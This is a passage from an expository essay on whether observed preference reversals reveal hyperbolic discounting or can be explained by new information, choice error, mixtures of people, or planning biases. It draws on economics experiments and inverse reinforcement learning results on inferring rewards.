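Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, and only four of them gave time-invariant answers. That fits a change in circumstances better than a fixed hyperbolic rule, though he had no record of how much cash the students had. The expected stakes were also well below $100, because he paid only about four students in each class of 30 from the $100 lists. The lists with $10 payments gave similar results.

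### Switches caused by new information

Asking people twice about the same date is the better test, but they may learn something between the two questions. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows how much this matters for Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment.

In their example everyone is time-consistent. On the day, each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. A person who doesn't yet know how they will feel expects the unhealthy snack to be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 compared with the healthy one, and so plans to eat the healthy one. Let 38 per cent of people be in this position and let the rest already know. Then 50 per cent choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 per cent choose it on the day, roughly as in the experiment.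 About 30 per cent switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. (The paper puts the switchers at 38 per cent, but that includes the people who turn out to feel gorged and don't switch.)

Strack and Taubinsky prove that this kind of explanation is nearly always available. Their main theorem covers options that lie along a line, when each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. This includes any choice between two options. If the observer has the full advance ranking, the data contradict time-consistency only if people prefer one option in advance and then the other on every later occasion. They know of no study of revised choices that found this pattern.

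The theorem uses only the order in which people rank their options, so it allows preferences of any strength. If a person has a 1 per cent chance of wanting the healthy snack on the day, the explanation works only if that craving is more than 99 times as strong as the usual preference for the unhealthy one. An observer may reasonably reject this explanation, but must then make an assumption about how strong cravings can be.

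Estimates of present bias are just as sensitive to researchers' assumptions. Strack and Taubinsky imagine a worker who plans to split a task equally between two periods but, when the first period arrives, does 45 per cent of the task in it on average. The usual assumptions about how people learn how burdensome the work will be imply a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how steeply the burden rises with the amount of work. Other assumptions fit the data equally well but give values from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an extreme bias towards the future.

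### Choices made with error

People also answer the same question differently on different occasions, for no reason that an observer can see. A common model, the logit or Boltzmann rule, makes the probability of choosing A depend on its lead over B:

probability of A = 1/(1 + exp(−gap))

Here the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. In the running example, the gap at delay k is 4 × 0.9^k.

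| Delay | Gap | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.505 |

The probability of choosing A falls towards one half but never below it. Discounting can therefore look like a weakening preference for A, but not like a preference for B.

A probability of 0.80 at delay 10 would also result if the person did not discount and r(A) fell from 10 to about 7.4, or if the gap stayed the same and the person answered less carefully. But if the person chose A only 20 per cent of the time, the gap would have to be about −1.39, and no positive discount factor can produce a negative gap from these rewards.

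Single answers are much less informative than probabilities. Suppose an observer asks many such people once about today and once about a date ten steps away. Although everyone prefers A on both dates, about 20 per cent will choose A for today and B for the later date, while only 1.4 per cent will do the opposite, so the switches look systematic.

Pooling people's choices can hide even more. In an experiment described in the Columbia University lecture slides *Time Preferences*, 60 per cent of thirsty subjects preferred juice now to twice as much five minutes later. When the delays were 20 and 25 minutes, only 30 per cent preferred the smaller amount. According to the slides, changing tastes can't easily explain this shift, because tastes should change in random directions.

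One exponential discounter with logit errors can't produce that shift either, because the share choosing the smaller drink crosses one half. A mixture of two kinds of discounter can come close. Suppose the smaller drink is worth 20 and the larger 40, and 60 per cent of subjects multiply value by 0.4 for every five minutes of delay, while the rest don't discount. The impatient group first compares 20 with 16 and takes the smaller drink 98 per cent of the time. When both drinks are twenty minutes further off, the gap shrinks from 4 to 0.1, so this group chooses almost at random. The patient group always waits for the larger drink. Overall, 59 per cent of subjects choose the smaller drink at first, and 32 per cent do after the added delay. To exclude this explanation, the observer needs repeated choices from the same people.

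How a question is asked can also create a reversal. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models someone who must price $27 in 750 days and $8.25 in 30 days in terms of money today. The more distant sum is harder to compare with money today, so the price they give it is pulled towards the middle of the range from $0 to $27. They may therefore price the $27 higher but choose the $8.25 when comparing the two directly, even though their preferences haven't changed.

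### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In machine learning, the observer's task of inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent turns rewards into actions. Schultheis and colleagues instead use decisions to estimate the discount function, and tested their method on two simulated problems.

Skalse and Abate examine what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards when the agent doesn't discount exponentially. In their gym example, a naive hyperbolic agent buys a membership and then goes home. A sophisticated one goes home without buying, and a "resolute" one, which keeps to its first plan, buys the membership and exercises. Only the naive agent's choices are visibly inconsistent. An observer who sees someone go straight home can't tell whether that person is a sophisticated hyperbolic agent or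 dislikes exercise.

Discounting is hard to tell from changed taste because the observer sees only the path the agent took, not what it would have done on other paths. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds that it is very hard to work out what inconsistent models imply for such data, but that this becomes tractable with several observations and fewer assumptions about the form of the preferences.

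Knowing the discount function doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent gives the next step a weight of 1/2 and chooses between two actions. The first brings a reward of 6 now. The second leads to a state where the agent has nothing further to decide, and the observer considers two possible sets of rewards for it:

| Rewards for the second action | Value with next-step weight 1/2 | Value with γ = 0.9 |
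|---|---|---|
| 0 now, 10 at the next step | 5 | 9 |
| 5 now, 0 at the next step | 5 | 5 |

Both sets of rewards give the second action a value of 5 for this agent, so they predict the same behaviour, including the same probability of error. But an observer acting on the agent's behalf with γ = 0.9 should take the second action under the first set, because it is worth 9 and the first action is worth 6, and should take the first action under the second set.

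Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment that must end within a fixed number of steps, for every reward function there is another that leads to identical behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. The exception is when the agent's weight on the next step equals γ. Even then, the ambiguity arises in some environments if the agent's later weights aren't exponential. The result holds even with unlimited data from a single environment.

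The ambiguity comes from the mismatch between two sets of weights, so an exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would produce it too. In the example, an experiment that delayed whatever the second state brings by one more step could resolve it. If the agent's weight at delay 2 were 1/3, the second action would then be worth 3.3 under the first set of rewards but still 5 under the second.

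### Preferences and planning errors

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help if the observer also doubts the agent's competence. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a "planner", the rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

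An agent that always chooses A over B may have rewards of 10 for A and 6 for B and a planner that seeks high rewards, but its choices fit equally well with rewards of −10 and −6 and a planner that seeks low rewards. Like the second planner, a date-anchored agent with a negative discount factor seeks low rewards on alternate dates.

Choosing the simplest explanation can't separate a sensible account of a person from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards together, and reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd accounts are also about as simple as any account can be. In one, the agent has no preferences and just follows a fixed list of actions. In another, whatever the agent does has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, so the agent never makes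 a mistake.

Their argument allows three explanations of why someone in the snack experiment planned to eat an apple but ate a Mars bar. The person's taste may have changed, they may value health but plan badly, or they may have no preferences about snacks at all. An observer who acted on the wrong explanation could do serious harm. For any policy the observer follows, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

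The proofs about absurd accounts require a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make the true account the shortest. The claim that the true account is more complex than the absurd ones is weaker, because it is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational.

They also accept that people constantly judge one another's aims and often agree. They infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs don't come from observation alone. An economist makes this kind of assumption when they assume that tastes are stable and attribute every reversal to discounting.

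### Prices, repeated choices, commitments and reasons

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in the published version of their paper, show that an observer can identify time-inconsistency when people can price the alternatives in something whose value to them doesn't change between the two times they are asked, such as money in the distant future. Random cravings spread these prices out without changing their average. In the paper's snack example, a person who doesn't yet know how they will feel prices the unhealthy snack at −0.2 relative to the healthy one. On the day, the price is either 1 or −5, depending on how they feel, and the probability-weighted average is still −0.2.

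Present bias changes how much later money a person would pay to get one snack instead of the other. Suppose the Mars bar brings 4 more units of pleasure on the day, the apple brings 4.5 more units of health later, β = 0.8, δ = 1, and each dollar of later money is worth 1 unit. In advance, β applies to everything and cancels out, so the person would pay 50 cents of later money for the apple. On the day, β applies only to the health and the money. The Mars bar then leads by 4 − 0.8 × 4.5 = 0.4 units, and a later dollar counts as 0.8 units, so the person would pay 50 cents of later money for the Mars bar.

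An unforeseen change of taste would also change the average price, but repeated choices can help distinguish it from present bias. A naive person with present bias plans to eat an apple next week, eats a Mars bar instead, and then plans on an apple again, but someone whose taste has changed for good plans on a Mars bar the next time. If the observer suspects that hunger is the cause, they can vary it by offering the choice after lunch.

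An agent with fixed rewards, exponential weights and correct beliefs never pays for a commitment that only removes its own options, so a person who does pay probably expects some conflict with a later self. But that conflict may come from a foreseen change of taste as easily as from discounting. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, describe an agent with a β of 1/8 who foresees her impatience and prefers to face a tax on finishing a task, because the tax makes her later selves hold out for a high payoff.

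A refusal to commit is also ambiguous, since a person who expects to learn something useful has a reason to keep options open. In an experiment on disclosing personal data, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) found that participants on average valued flexibility more than pre-commitment. Strack and Taubinsky show that adding decisions about commitment contracts to data on revised choices doesn't remove the ambiguity.

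People can also explain their choices. "I was hungrier than I expected" points to a changed reward, and "I meant to have the apple but couldn't wait" points to the weight on the present. Such reports are most useful when the observer collects them before the choice. Someone who says on Wednesday that they will want a green shirt on Saturday is reporting a taste that depends on the date, and the observer can check the report against Saturday's choice. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's accounts of their own values shift with details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.
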